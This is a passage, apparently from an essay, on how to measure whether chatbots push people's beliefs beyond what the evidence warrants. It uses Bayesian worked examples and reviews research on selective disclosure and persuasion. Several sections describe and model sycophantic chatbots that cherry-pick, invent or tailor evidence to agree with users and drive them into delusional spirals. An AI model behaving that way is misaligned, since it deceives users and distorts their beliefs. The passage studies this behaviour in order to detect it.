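People who heard the story told plainly have an updating ratio of 1.3, the same as everyone who gets this evidence neutrally, so the new measure correctly shows that the chatbot did not cause the over-updating. Ordinary error explains almost none of the movement after the frightening version. Of the 2.8 bits missing in the flattery case, people would have missed about 0.9 anyway, and the flattery accounts for the other 2.0. In the last case, the residents end up exactly at the warranted posterior, and only the comparison with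 neutral delivery shows that the alarm had an effect.

The new measure also avoids the disputes about likelihoods. Both groups received the same evidence, so the warranted change is the same for both and disappears when we subtract one from the other:

(change with tactic − warranted change) − (change with neutral delivery − warranted change) = change with tactic − change with neutral delivery

Two judges who assign the survey likelihood ratios of 2 and 8 will still agree on the 0.4-bit difference. That difference shows how much the tactic changed people's beliefs, but not whether it moved them toward or away from what the evidence supports. To determine that, a researcher still has to use Bayes' rule to calculate the warranted posterior, with all the difficulties that involves.

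A comparison between groups cannot establish what happened to one person. Hana has no neutral counterpart to compare her with, and individuals vary widely even in the card experiment. If people's changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, 200 people in each group would give a margin of error of about 0.3 bits on the difference. That is precise enough to detect the alarm's average effect, but Hana's 60% could still be how she reacts to any story about a sick child.

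Neutral delivery can also be hard to define. Removing the frightening details from the story may also remove evidence, because the severity of the girl's illness could indicate how much lead was in the water. Keeping the details but using a flat tone would preserve the evidence, but some fear would remain. As a precaution, researchers can have outside judges estimate the likelihood ratio of each version. If the estimates differ, the two groups did not receive the same evidence, and part of the difference in how much their beliefs changed may be legitimate.

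### Clear explanation or pressure

Even with identical evidence, a difference from neutral delivery isn't necessarily a bad sign. Neutral text can be dull, and a reader like Jamal might skim it. A chatbot that explains the test results clearly, with a good diagram, will probably change people's beliefs more than the bare table would. It does so by helping them reason, but in the comparison it would look the same as a pressure tactic.

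Researchers could try to separate the two by varying the strength of the evidence. Someone who understands evidence better should respond more to strong evidence without responding more to weak evidence, as the more reflective participants did in the card experiment. Flattery or alarm might instead push people by a similar amount whatever the evidence is. Suppose the average changes come out like this:

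| Delivery | Weak story (0.3 bits warranted) | Strong test results (3.2 bits warranted) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.4 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Clear explanation | 0.3 bits | 3.0 bits |
| Flattery | 1.1 bits | 3.0 bits |

With the strong test results, explanation and flattery bring people equally close to the warranted change in belief, and closer than neutral delivery does. With the weak story, people who got a clear explanation moved by the right amount, while people who got flattery moved almost four times as far as warranted. A researcher who tested only the strong evidence could easily mistake flattery for good teaching.

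The test isn't conclusive, because a tactic's effect can vary with the evidence. Alarm might make people respond more to strong evidence of danger but no differently to weak evidence, and its effect would then look like that of a good explanation. A clear but one-sided explanation can also make people more sensitive to evidence for one conclusion but not the other. Testing evidence that points in both directions would help.

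### From cause to route

A well-designed comparison can therefore provide good evidence that the AI's conduct explains a mismatch, but it does not prove that the influence bypassed people's reasoning. Conduct can also affect beliefs through reasoning, without manipulation. For example, if a chatbot expresses alarm only when there is cause, people reason well when they respond to that alarm, but they would still move further than the neutral group.

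Asking people for their own likelihoods could narrow this down. Suppose the frightened group says that stories like the girl's are 3.5 times as common in towns with bad water, while the neutral group says 1.3 times. The frightened group's new belief then fits its own estimates, so the fear probably distorted those estimates, unless people chose them afterwards to justify the belief. If both groups say 1.3 but only the frightened group moves to 60%, its new belief does not fit its own estimates, which would be a stronger sign of bypassed reasoning.

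Researchers would also need to test whether the measure has any connection to bypassed reasoning in practice. They would need examples of influence that they had good independent grounds to call bypassing, such as mere repetition of a claim, and examples of honest but forceful argument. If the repetition produced a large excess over neutral delivery and the honest argument produced little, the measure would have some support. The card, radiology and dipstick experiments cannot provide that support because none included a persuader. They do show how large ordinary errors can be, and that researchers should subtract them.

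### Manipulation with an updating ratio of 1

The opposite mistake is to assume that a normal updating ratio means reasoning wasn't bypassed. Because people usually under-update, a chatbot has plenty of room to pressure them toward a conclusion that the evidence supports, as the alarm did in the survey example. In the card experiment, the typical person had an updating ratio of about 0.7 when the likelihood ratio was 9, so a manipulator could shift that person's belief by almost one more bit before the person appeared to over-update.

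Errors can also cancel within one conversation. Suppose a chatbot gives someone the story about the girl, with a likelihood ratio of 1.22, and then the test results, with a likelihood ratio of 9. Together they have a ratio of about 11, if they are independent, and warrant a rise from 30% to about 82%. The chatbot frightens the person into treating the story as if its ratio were 3.66, and then flatters them into treating the tests as if theirs were 3. These also multiply to about 11:

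| | Warranted belief | Reported belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 30% | 30% |
| After the story | 34% | 61% |
| After the test results | 82% | 82% |

The updating ratio for the whole conversation is 1, although the chatbot distorted the person's response to both pieces of evidence. Asking for the person's belief after each message would reveal these distortions. Comparing only the final belief with the result of neutral delivery would show a difference of about 0.8 bits, but not that fear shifted the belief by 1.5 bits and flattery shifted it by 0.7 bits in the opposite direction.

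Neither precaution helps if the chatbot influences the user only through its choice of evidence. Without flattery or alarming language, it could show a resident real measurements from the worst street in town and leave out all the others. A resident who updated perfectly on those measurements would have a ratio of 1, and a neutral version of the same measurements would have the same effect. A sycophantic chatbot that picks only the facts a user wants to hear could similarly mislead even an ideal Bayesian who took those facts at face value.

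## Evidence that the AI selected or invented

A resident who takes measurements from the worst street in town at face value treats them as a fair sample, although the chatbot picked them. Nothing in Bayes' rule requires this. She could instead ask how likely the chatbot was to show her these measurements if the water was over the limit, and how likely if it was not. The belief she would then reach is the source-aware posterior, and it uses this likelihood ratio:

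source-aware likelihood ratio = P(the AI says this if the claim is true) / P(the AI says this if the claim is false)

The usual standard in economic theory is a listener who understands the speaker's strategy. Little (2023) defines a fully rational listener this way in an overview of formal models of persuasion. Bull and Watson (2017), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, apply the standard to juries, which can learn from a piece of evidence at face value and also from a litigant's choice to disclose it.

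### How selection changes what a fact is worth

Take the taps that give a high reading with probability 3/5 in towns over the limit and 2/5 in other towns, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for one tap picked at random. Now suppose that Kira's chatbot has readings from two taps and always mentions a high one if it can. In a town over the limit, both readings are low only 16% of the time (2/5 × 2/5), so the chatbot mentions a high reading 84% of the time. In a town within the limit, it does so 64% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 84/64, or about 1.31. For a chatbot that picks from n taps, the ratio is:

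(1 − (2/5)ⁿ) / (1 − (3/5)ⁿ)

With ten taps it is about 1.006, because the chatbot can almost always find a high reading whatever the water is like.

| How the chatbot picks a reading | Likelihood ratio of a high reading | Likelihood ratio of a low reading | Belief after a high reading, from 30% | Belief after a low reading, from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tap at random | 1.5 | 0.67 | 39% | 22% |
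| A high one from two taps, if there is one | 1.31 | 0.44 | 36% | 16% |
| A high one from ten taps, if there is one | 1.006 | 0.017 | 30% | 0.7% |

This chatbot mentions a low reading only when all ten are low, so its selection makes a low reading almost conclusive, even though it makes a high one nearly useless as evidence.

The differences grow over a conversation. If Kira hears about ten high readings, each from a new set of taps, the readings taken at face value warrant a rise from 30% to 96%. They warrant a rise to 87% if the chatbot picked each one from two taps, and only to 31% if it picked each one from ten taps.

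Selection can also make a fact stronger evidence. If a chatbot checks three taps and reports a reading typical of the majority, a high reading has a likelihood ratio of 1.84, which is more than a high reading chosen at random would have. Someone who trusts a careful summary more than a random fact may therefore be right to change their belief by more than the face value of the evidence warrants.

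### When a weak argument counts against a claim

A fact that favors a claim can be a reason to doubt the claim if the speaker should have had stronger evidence. Jurors may reason this way when a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence. Psychologists use the term "weak evidence effect" for cases where such an argument lowers people's belief in the conclusion it supports.

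Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this explanation with a game called the Stick Contest. Five hidden sticks are between 1 and 9 inches long, and a judge must decide whether their average length is more or less than 5 inches. One contestant earns a reward if the judge says "longer", the other if the judge says "shorter", and each can reveal one stick. The 723 participants first said which stick from an example set they expected each contestant to show, and then played the judge.

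About two-thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw weak evidence, such as a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", their average belief in that contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The average for the other third stayed at 50.1. Participants chose their own expectations, so the two groups may also have differed in attention or motivation, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. But models that ignore the contestant's motives would not predict the link between expectations and judgments.

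The first group's reaction was reasonable and, if anything, too mild. If each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from 1 to 9, the chance that the five sticks average more than 5 inches is 54% when the 6-inch stick was chosen at random, and about 3% when it is the longest of the five. A researcher who treated the stick as randomly chosen would record that these participants moved in the wrong direction.

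The effect depends on what evidence the speaker could have offered. Barnett and colleagues note that missing evidence means little if the speaker doesn't know much. Suppose a chatbot that has read a great deal argues that the water is bad, and its only evidence is that a doctor is worried. If the chatbot was trying to make its best case, it should lower a listener's belief that the water is bad more than a neighbor with the same story would.

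### People allow for selection, but not enough

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) measured how much people correct for the selection of evidence when they know about it. The 414 students played in pairs. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls had the letter A, compared with 10% in the yellow urn. The sender knew the urn's color, saw some of its balls and could show the receiver one of them. Senders earned more when the receiver was more confident that the urn was red, while receivers earned more for accuracy.

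When the computer drew only one ball, an A had a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and warranted a belief of 82%, which was also the receivers' average answer. When senders could choose from 50 balls, nearly every sender had an A to show, whatever the color. If every sender showed their best ball, an A would warrant a belief of just over 50%. Receivers answered 64% on average, so they made a little over half of the full correction for this selection.

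In most versions, the majority of senders picked the balls that helped them most, but a minority avoided showing favorable balls when the urn was yellow, although it cost them money. This made an A somewhat more informative than the theory implies. Even after allowing for senders' actual behavior, Farina and colleagues found that receivers overestimated the chance of a red urn by about 10 percentage points in this version.

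Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied a source that behaved more like a sycophantic chatbot, because it showed people evidence that agreed with them. Participants estimated the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number, guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and then saw mostly numbers that fitted their guess. They knew the rule that determined which numbers they saw, and had to answer questions about it before starting.

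In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100 and would be 70 on average, so the best estimate was 110. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw a 70 on the screen for each missing number. Most participants who answered consistently either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them. A reminder to think about the unseen numbers reduced the error by about half, which suggests that many people had not thought of them.

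Participants in both experiments had the advantage of knowing how the source chose its evidence. Someone talking with a chatbot seldom knows this, and may also have to consider that some of the evidence isn't real.

### Invented evidence

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyzes a source, such as a central bank, that sometimes gives its official report and otherwise says whatever the country's leader wants. The same idea applies to a chatbot that sometimes invents its evidence. Suppose it reports the real result of a survey like Ana's with probability x, and otherwise claims a positive result. With that survey's rates of 80% and 20%, the source-aware likelihood ratio is:

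(0.8x + 1 − x) / (0.2x + 1 − x)

If the chatbot never invents results, the likelihood ratio is 4, which warrants a rise in belief from 30% to 63%. If it invents them 10% of the time, the ratio is 2.9, which warrants a rise from 30% to 56%. If it invents them half the time, the ratio is 1.5.

Even a small risk of invention limits how strong the evidence from a chatbot's report can be. With a 10% risk, a report of a positive result has a likelihood ratio of at most 10, even if the test itself is never wrong, because the chatbot would claim a positive result in 10% of safe towns. Users can get past this limit only by checking the evidence, for example by opening the original survey.

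### An ideal Bayesian and a sycophantic chatbot

Sycophantic chatbots can select and invent evidence, and they adapt it to what the user has just said. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled such conversations to explain reports of people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with chatbots. They cite a project that had documented almost 300 such cases.

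In the model, the user wants to know whether a claim is true and starts at 50%. A conversation has 100 rounds, each with four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing it in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% confident in the claim, she says that it is true with probability 70% and that it is false with probability 30%.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each favors the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
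3. The chatbot replies with one fact. With probability π, it gives the reply that will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she just stated, even if it has to misreport the fact. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues varied π, the degree of sycophancy, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and simulated 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

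The naive user assumes that the chatbot picks facts at random and reports them truthfully. Each fact therefore multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, and she becomes 99% confident in the falsehood once she has heard twelve more facts for it than for the truth. With an impartial chatbot, this happens in less than 1% of conversations. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, it happens in half of them, because the replies contain no information about the world and her first opinion determines her final belief. The rate is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only 10% of replies are sycophantic.

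Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every setting, so invention alone did not explain the earlier result.

They then limited the sycophantic chatbot to true facts. Spirals became less common, but at 10% sycophancy the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. The two-tap example shows how this can happen. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the chatbot's two facts favors the falsehood, so when the user states the falsehood, a fully sycophantic chatbot can support it with a true fact in 64% of its replies. An impartial chatbot would give her a fact that favors the truth in 60% of its replies. The more she believes the falsehood, the more often she states it, and the more support for it she receives.

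If the benchmark is calculated by taking each fact at face value, all these naive users have an updating ratio of exactly 1, including those who end up 99% confident in something false.

### A user who suspects sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues also modeled an informed user. She knows how sycophantic replies work but not how often the chatbot gives them (π), and at first she considers every value of π equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about both the claim and the chatbot. If its replies agree with her suspiciously often, she gives them less weight.

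This user had far fewer spirals, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still had more than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels of sycophancy, the rate fell because she quickly noticed the pattern. When the chatbot could use only true facts, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot once at least 20% of replies were sycophantic, and the truthful chatbot misled her more often than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts are harder to detect statistically than invented ones.

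The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title covers two different results. The naive user reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot, and nothing limits how often that can mislead her. The informed user's assumptions are correct, so if she starts at 50%, probability theory limits her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood to at most 1 in 99. This limit applies to the average across the degrees of sycophancy she considers possible, so the chance can be higher for some of them. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from misplaced trust. The remaining risk could still matter at scale, since Chandra and colleagues point out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

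Records of real conversations are consistent with parts of this picture. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to users in 37.5% of chatbot messages and sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the messages significantly better than one in which the chatbot didn't influence the user. Both papers studied conversations in which delusions had appeared, so their results don't show how common such spirals are. The better fit is also only indirect evidence about causes.

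### Examples that fit the user's guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) combines a similar theory with an experiment. In its model, a user has seen some data and assigns different probabilities to several hypotheses. She tells the chatbot one of them, chosen with probability proportional to her belief in it. An unbiased chatbot would answer with a new example from the world, and enough of these would lead her to the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead makes up an example that would be typical if her hypothesis were correct. She believes the example came from the world and updates on it by Bayes' rule.

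Each kind of example then appears exactly as often as her own beliefs predict, so on average it cannot change them:

average of P(hypothesis | old data, new example) = P(hypothesis | old data)

The average doesn't show how individual beliefs change. Suppose 100 residents each give a 30% chance that the water is over the limit, and about 30 of them tell the chatbot that it is, while about 70 say it isn't. If the chatbot keeps supplying readings that match what each resident said, the 30 will become nearly certain that the water is over the limit and the 70 nearly certain that it isn't. The average belief will still be about 30%, and all of this will happen whether or not the water is actually over the limit.

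For the experiment, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to play a version of a classic psychological task. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. They stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be correct, and received another sequence from an AI agent, for three rounds in all. The agent ran on GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, with different instructions for different groups:

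| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The chatbot without special instructions had the same effect, within the study's margins, as one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. Most still did not find it, but their confidence fell sharply, as it should when a guess turns out to be wrong.

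A confirming example is convincing because it would be strong evidence if the AI had picked it at random. Suppose the numbers go up to 20, and a participant who suspects the rule is "even numbers that rise by two" sees 8-10-12. Only 8 sequences fit her rule, while 1,000 fit the rule "any three even numbers". If the AI picked at random from the sequences the true rule allows, 8-10-12 would have a likelihood ratio of 125 in favor of her guess. If the AI picked it because it fits her guess, she would have seen a sequence like it under either rule, so the ratio is 1.

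The experiment has some weaknesses. It took most people about five minutes and concerned a rule they had no reason to care about. In the group that saw random sequences, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the AI confirmed, so the measured drop in confidence may be somewhat inaccurate. Batista and Griffiths also did not ask participants how they thought the AI chose its sequences, so we cannot tell whether people took the sequences for random examples, as the theory assumes, or found agreement reassuring.

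### Persuading someone who knows the strategy

Even a listener who understands the source completely can be influenced. In the main example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly.

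An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants, it incriminates all 300 who are guilty and 300 of the 700 who are innocent. The judge knows all this, so after an incriminating result she puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50%, and she convicts. The prosecutor gets 600 convictions, twice as many as with a perfect investigation.

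The judge's beliefs are correct throughout. She puts the probability of guilt at 50% in 60% of cases and at 0% in the rest, which averages to her prior of 30%. The prosecutor cannot change that average, but he can arrange for her belief to reach the threshold for conviction as often as possible. Her updating ratio is 1 even by the source-aware standard, so no test based on her beliefs would reveal his influence. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare her decisions with those she would have made after a better investigation.

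This differs from cherry-picking, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the sender cannot hide a result after seeing it. A chatbot would be in the prosecutor's position if it chose which question to investigate and then reported whatever it found. For example, it could suggest a cheap lead test that often gives false alarms, tell the user how often, and honestly report the result.

### What a user could be expected to know

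Kira's chatbot told her about ten high readings, each of which it had picked from ten taps. Suppose she now gives a 96% chance that the water is over the limit. If the readings are taken at face value, her updating ratio is 1, and a researcher who looks only at the content of the messages would find no fault with the chatbot. The source-aware posterior is 31%, and by that standard she has over-updated by almost 6 bits. But judging her this way seems unfair if she could not have known how the chatbot chose the readings.

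Researchers usually know what instructions they gave an AI, but participants often do not, and public information about the model is of limited help. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) points out that a high score on a mathematics test is weak evidence of how reliable a model will be on a legal question or someone's taxes. Its theory also implies that the direction of the bias can vary. A model with an incentive to seem reliable may exaggerate because bold answers look well informed, but it may lean toward what users already believe if they check surprising answers more often. A user who corrects for flattery could therefore correct in the wrong direction.

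Sometimes users have enough information to allow for how the evidence was selected. If Kira had asked the chatbot for "readings that show our water is bad", she would have made the selection herself, and we could fairly expect her to allow for it. People may still not do this. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people searched online with one-sided phrases, such as "caffeine health risks", and did not recognize that their queries were biased.

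Researchers could also ask users what they expect of the chatbot, for example how often it would mention a high reading in a town with safe water. The answers would give each person their own source-aware benchmark. Researchers should ask before the conversation, since flattery can affect the answer. Batista and Griffiths describe studies in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Chandra and colleagues cite other studies in which some users who noticed the sycophancy became skeptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

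The cleanest solution is to control what participants know. The experimenter could tell a randomly chosen half exactly how the chatbot picks its readings. The source-aware posterior is then a fair standard for that half, and the face-value posterior is a reasonable standard for the other half if the chatbot presented the readings as ordinary. Some informed participants will still over-update, as many of Enke's participants did.

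### Scoring deception separately

Like Dev with his false error rate, Kira reasoned well from what she had reason to believe, but a researcher who recorded only that would miss how the chatbot misled her. It would be better to divide her change of belief, in log odds, into three parts:

observed change = change warranted by how the AI really chose its evidence + extra change warranted by what the user had reason to believe about the AI + remainder

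The second part measures how misleading the evidence was, and the remainder is how far the user's belief exceeded what they had reason to believe. Here are the results for Kira and two other residents, Leo and Mina, who heard about the same ten readings and also started at 30%. Only Mina knew how the chatbot picked them.

| | Reported belief | Observed change | Warranted by the real selection | Misleading part | Remainder |
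|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kira (not told) | 96% | 5.8 bits | 0.1 bits | 5.8 bits | 0 |
| Leo (not told) | 99% | 7.9 bits | 0.1 bits | 5.8 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Mina (told) | 96% | 5.8 bits | 0.1 bits | 0 | 5.8 bits |

The figures do not add up exactly because of rounding. The chatbot misled Kira and Leo equally, but Leo also moved 2 bits further than the readings justified when taken at face value. This could be ordinary error or the effect of something else the chatbot said. Mina holds the same belief as Kira, but nobody deceived her, so the researcher would need to find out why she ignored what she knew.

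The misleading part does not depend on how anyone reacts, so a researcher could calculate it even for a user who ignored the chatbot. It also covers invented evidence. If a chatbot always claims a positive survey result with a face-value likelihood ratio of 4, the claim warrants no change in belief, so all 2 bits are misleading. The score does not measure intent, which seems right for chatbots. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model does not aim to convince the user of anything in particular, and misleads her only because it agrees with whatever she says.

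To calculate the score, the researcher needs to know what the chatbot would have said if the facts had been different. This is easier to test with an AI than with a person, because the researcher can run the same model again. They could give it tap readings from many towns, some over the limit and some not, and count how often it mentions a high reading in each group. An AI instructed to promote a conspiracy theory will argue for it whether or not it is true, so the fact that it does so has a likelihood ratio of 1. The arguments it finds may still be informative, since a false theory should be harder to defend. But the researcher can't rerun history with the theory true and then false, so they would have to estimate how good a case the AI could have made either way.

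## Arguments and value questions without a single warranted posterior

In the examples so far, the chatbot told residents something they did not know, even if it had selected or invented that information. A chatbot can also change someone's mind without new evidence, by pointing out what follows from their own beliefs or by suggesting a different reading of familiar facts. Many conversations are also about what ought to be done, which evidence alone cannot settle. In all these cases, Bayes' rule either gives no posterior to compare the person's new belief with or allows more than one.

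### An argument from what someone already believes

Nadia is 90% sure that every building connected to the town's water before 1950 has a lead pipe, and 90% sure that the town hall was connected before 1950. She has never considered these two beliefs together, and gives only a 30% chance that the town hall has a lead pipe. A chatbot points out that her two beliefs imply that it does, and she raises her estimate to 80%.

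Nadia's response seems good. If each of the two premises has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%, so the conclusion should get at least 80%. But the chatbot gave her no data. Its argument is equally valid whether or not the town hall has a lead pipe, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warranted change is zero. Her excess is therefore 3.2 bits, compared with 2.44 bits for the resident whom the chatbot won over with flattery and alarm.

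Nadia's initial confidence in the conclusion was too low by the standards of Bayesian theory. The standard theory requires logical omniscience, so a person must be certain of every logical truth and at least as confident in a claim as in anything that implies it. An ideal Bayesian with Nadia's confidence in the premises would already have been at least 80% confident in the conclusion, and the chatbot's argument would not have changed that confidence. The same arguments about bets and accuracy support both this requirement and Bayes' rule. Someone who doubts a logical truth should be willing to bet against it, and that bet loses in every possible world.

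Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, objects that the demand makes people count as irrational when they are doing nothing wrong. A student who has just learned to use truth tables is surely not irrational to doubt a complicated formula at first, or to grow more confident with each row she fills in. Memory causes a similar problem. The philosopher Schwarz points out that people can often combine two or three facts they know but fail with seven or eight, whereas standard Bayesianism assumes instant access to everything they know. A chatbot that only reminds people of things they know could therefore change their beliefs a great deal, often for the better.

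### Ruling out a possibility

Pettigrew adopts and extends a solution that Hacking proposed in 1967. A guaranteed loss shows that someone is irrational only if they are able to see that it is guaranteed. Hacking therefore counts only "personally possible" worlds, which the person has not yet ruled out by experience or reasoning. Before the conversation, it was personally possible for Nadia that both premises were true and the town hall still had no lead pipe. The chatbot's argument rules this out. On Pettigrew's account, she should drop that possibility and scale up the probabilities of the others, just as she would after learning an ordinary fact.

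This gives her a target, but not a unique one, because it depends on how much probability she had given to the dropped possibility. Her three answers show only that it was between 50% and 70%. She thought both premises were true with a probability of at least 80%, and at most 30 points of that could go with a lead pipe, which leaves at least 50. It could not be more than 70% because that was the whole chance she gave to there being no lead pipe. The new probability of the conclusion is:

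new probability = 30% / (1 − probability of the dropped possibility)

| Probability of the dropped possibility | Conclusion afterwards | Each premise afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 100% | 67% |

Once she sees that the premises imply the conclusion, her doubts about the conclusion count against the premises, and her confidence in them falls. A valid argument can therefore backfire, because someone with good reason to think the town hall has no lead pipe may sensibly give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion.

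A researcher could try to narrow the range by asking Nadia beforehand how likely it is that both premises are true and there is no lead pipe, but the question would probably reveal the argument. The method also treats her 30% as a considered judgment. If she guessed it without thinking about the building's age, it seems at least as reasonable for her to stay at 90% on each premise and raise the conclusion to 80%.

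Pettigrew uses a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good to answer the objection that Hacking's approach excuses people who never bother to think. The theorem implies that people should reason further when they can expect the improvement in their decisions to be worth more than the effort. Nadia's 30% was not a fault if nothing depended on it, but it would be if she was choosing where to fill bottles for a school trip. An ideal agent, for whom reasoning takes no effort, should still be logically omniscient.

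### Treating the argument as evidence

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, reached a different solution from a puzzle about science. In 1915, Einstein supported his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1, and under Bayes' rule it could not make the theory more probable. Garber's answer is that Einstein learned that the theory implied the known fact. Garber treats this implication as a separate claim, which people can be unsure of and can update on by Bayes' rule when they find out that it is true.

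In Garber's numerical example, someone is certain of the known fact and assigns a probability of 40% to the theory, 40% to the implication, and 30% to both being true. Learning that the implication holds should raise their belief in the theory to 30/40, or 75%. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, because they gave the implication a probability of 75% if the theory was true (30/40) and about 17% if it was false (10/60).

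Pettigrew notes that someone certain of the known fact already assigns zero probability to the theory being true and the fact false, so ruling out that possibility would have changed nothing here. Logical learning therefore needs both methods.

With Garber's method, researchers could score a purely logical argument much as they score a survey result. They would ask people beforehand how likely such an argument is to work if the conclusion is true, and how likely if it is false, but few people could give a meaningful answer. Garber also proves only that learning an implication can coherently raise a belief. He doesn't show how much the belief should rise, so the score would measure consistency with the person's own expectations.

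It is more practical to ask about the premises and the conclusion both before and after the conversation. Whatever Nadia's starting point, her final answers should satisfy:

probability of conclusion ≥ probability of first premise + probability of second premise − 1

If she ends at 90% on both premises and 50% on the conclusion, she has not taken in the argument or does not accept it. If she ends at 50% on both premises and 80% on the conclusion, her answers are coherent, but these premises can account for at most 50 of the 80 points, so the researcher should look for what accounts for the rest. If her confidence in a premise rises, the chatbot probably did more than draw an inference, and the researcher can apply the ordinary benchmark to whatever it told her about that premise.

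### A new reading of known facts

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Using Models to Persuade* (2021) studies persuaders who reinterpret what people already know without adding new information. A "model" in the paper is a set of likelihoods, which determine what the known facts are evidence for. In the theory, people adopt a persuader's model if, given their prior, it makes the known facts at least as probable as their existing model does. They then apply Bayes' rule with the new likelihoods.

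In one of their examples, Pat is considering an investment fund that did well last year. He starts from a 20% chance that any such fund is good, and will invest if he reaches 50%. He thinks that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have a year like that, which takes him to 43%. A broker would like to change his mind:

| Interpretation | High returns if the fund is good | High returns if it is bad | Overall probability of high returns | Pat's belief that the fund is good |
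|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat's own | 75% | 25% | 35% | 43% |
| "Only good funds do this well" | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| The broker's best | 100% | 18.75% | 35% | 57% |

Pat rejects the second interpretation because good funds are rare, so if it were true, high returns would be rarer than he thinks they are. The third interpretation explains the returns as well as his own, so he adopts it and invests.

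Whether Pat over-updated depends on the standard of warrant. By his original likelihoods, the returns warranted a rise from 20% to 43%, so his rise to 57% gives an updating ratio of 1.5. By his new likelihoods, the ratio is 1. If the researcher counts only evidence that was new in the conversation, Pat's whole move from 43% to 57% is excess, because the conversation contained no new evidence. When the chatbot gave Dev a false error rate for the survey, a researcher could look up the true one, but there may be no record that shows which of Pat's likelihoods are right. Without such a record, the researcher has no way to choose between the standards.

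The theory does set a limit on what reinterpretation can achieve. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that a persuader who has to match the fit of someone's original model cannot raise their belief above:

highest possible belief = prior / probability of the known facts under the original model

For Pat, the limit is 20/35, or 57%. If he had started at 10%, the limit would be 33%, and no interpretation could have persuaded him to invest. A study could use the limit as a test. If Pat judges interpretations by their fit, as in the theory, a new reading of last year's returns could not explain his ending at 80%.

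The limit is loose when the known facts are surprising or detailed. Suppose the fund had a very high return, which has a probability of only 7% under Pat's own model. The broker could persuade him that only good funds ever do so well, because that explanation gives the return a probability of 20%, and Pat would become certain that the fund is good. A long list of particular facts is usually improbable under the model a person starts with, so a persuader who has enough facts that are open to interpretation can get past almost any limit.

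### Choosing the interpretation after seeing the facts

Another example shows how a false interpretation can fit the data better than the truth. An entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, and assumes the rate never changed, should give the next company a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur says things are different now and only the last three companies count, which gives 80%. The exact sequence of results has a probability of 1.7% if the rate stayed the same and 8.3% if it changed after the second company. The investor therefore accepts the entrepreneur's story, even though the rate never changed.

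The story fits so well partly because the entrepreneur chose it after seeing the results. A more careful investor would also consider the other points at which the rate might have changed. Suppose that before seeing any results she thought there was a 50% chance of one change, equally likely after the first, second, third or fourth company. If she weights all five interpretations by their prior probability and fit, her answer is 70%. If she had instead thought there was a 10% chance of a change, her answer would be 61%.

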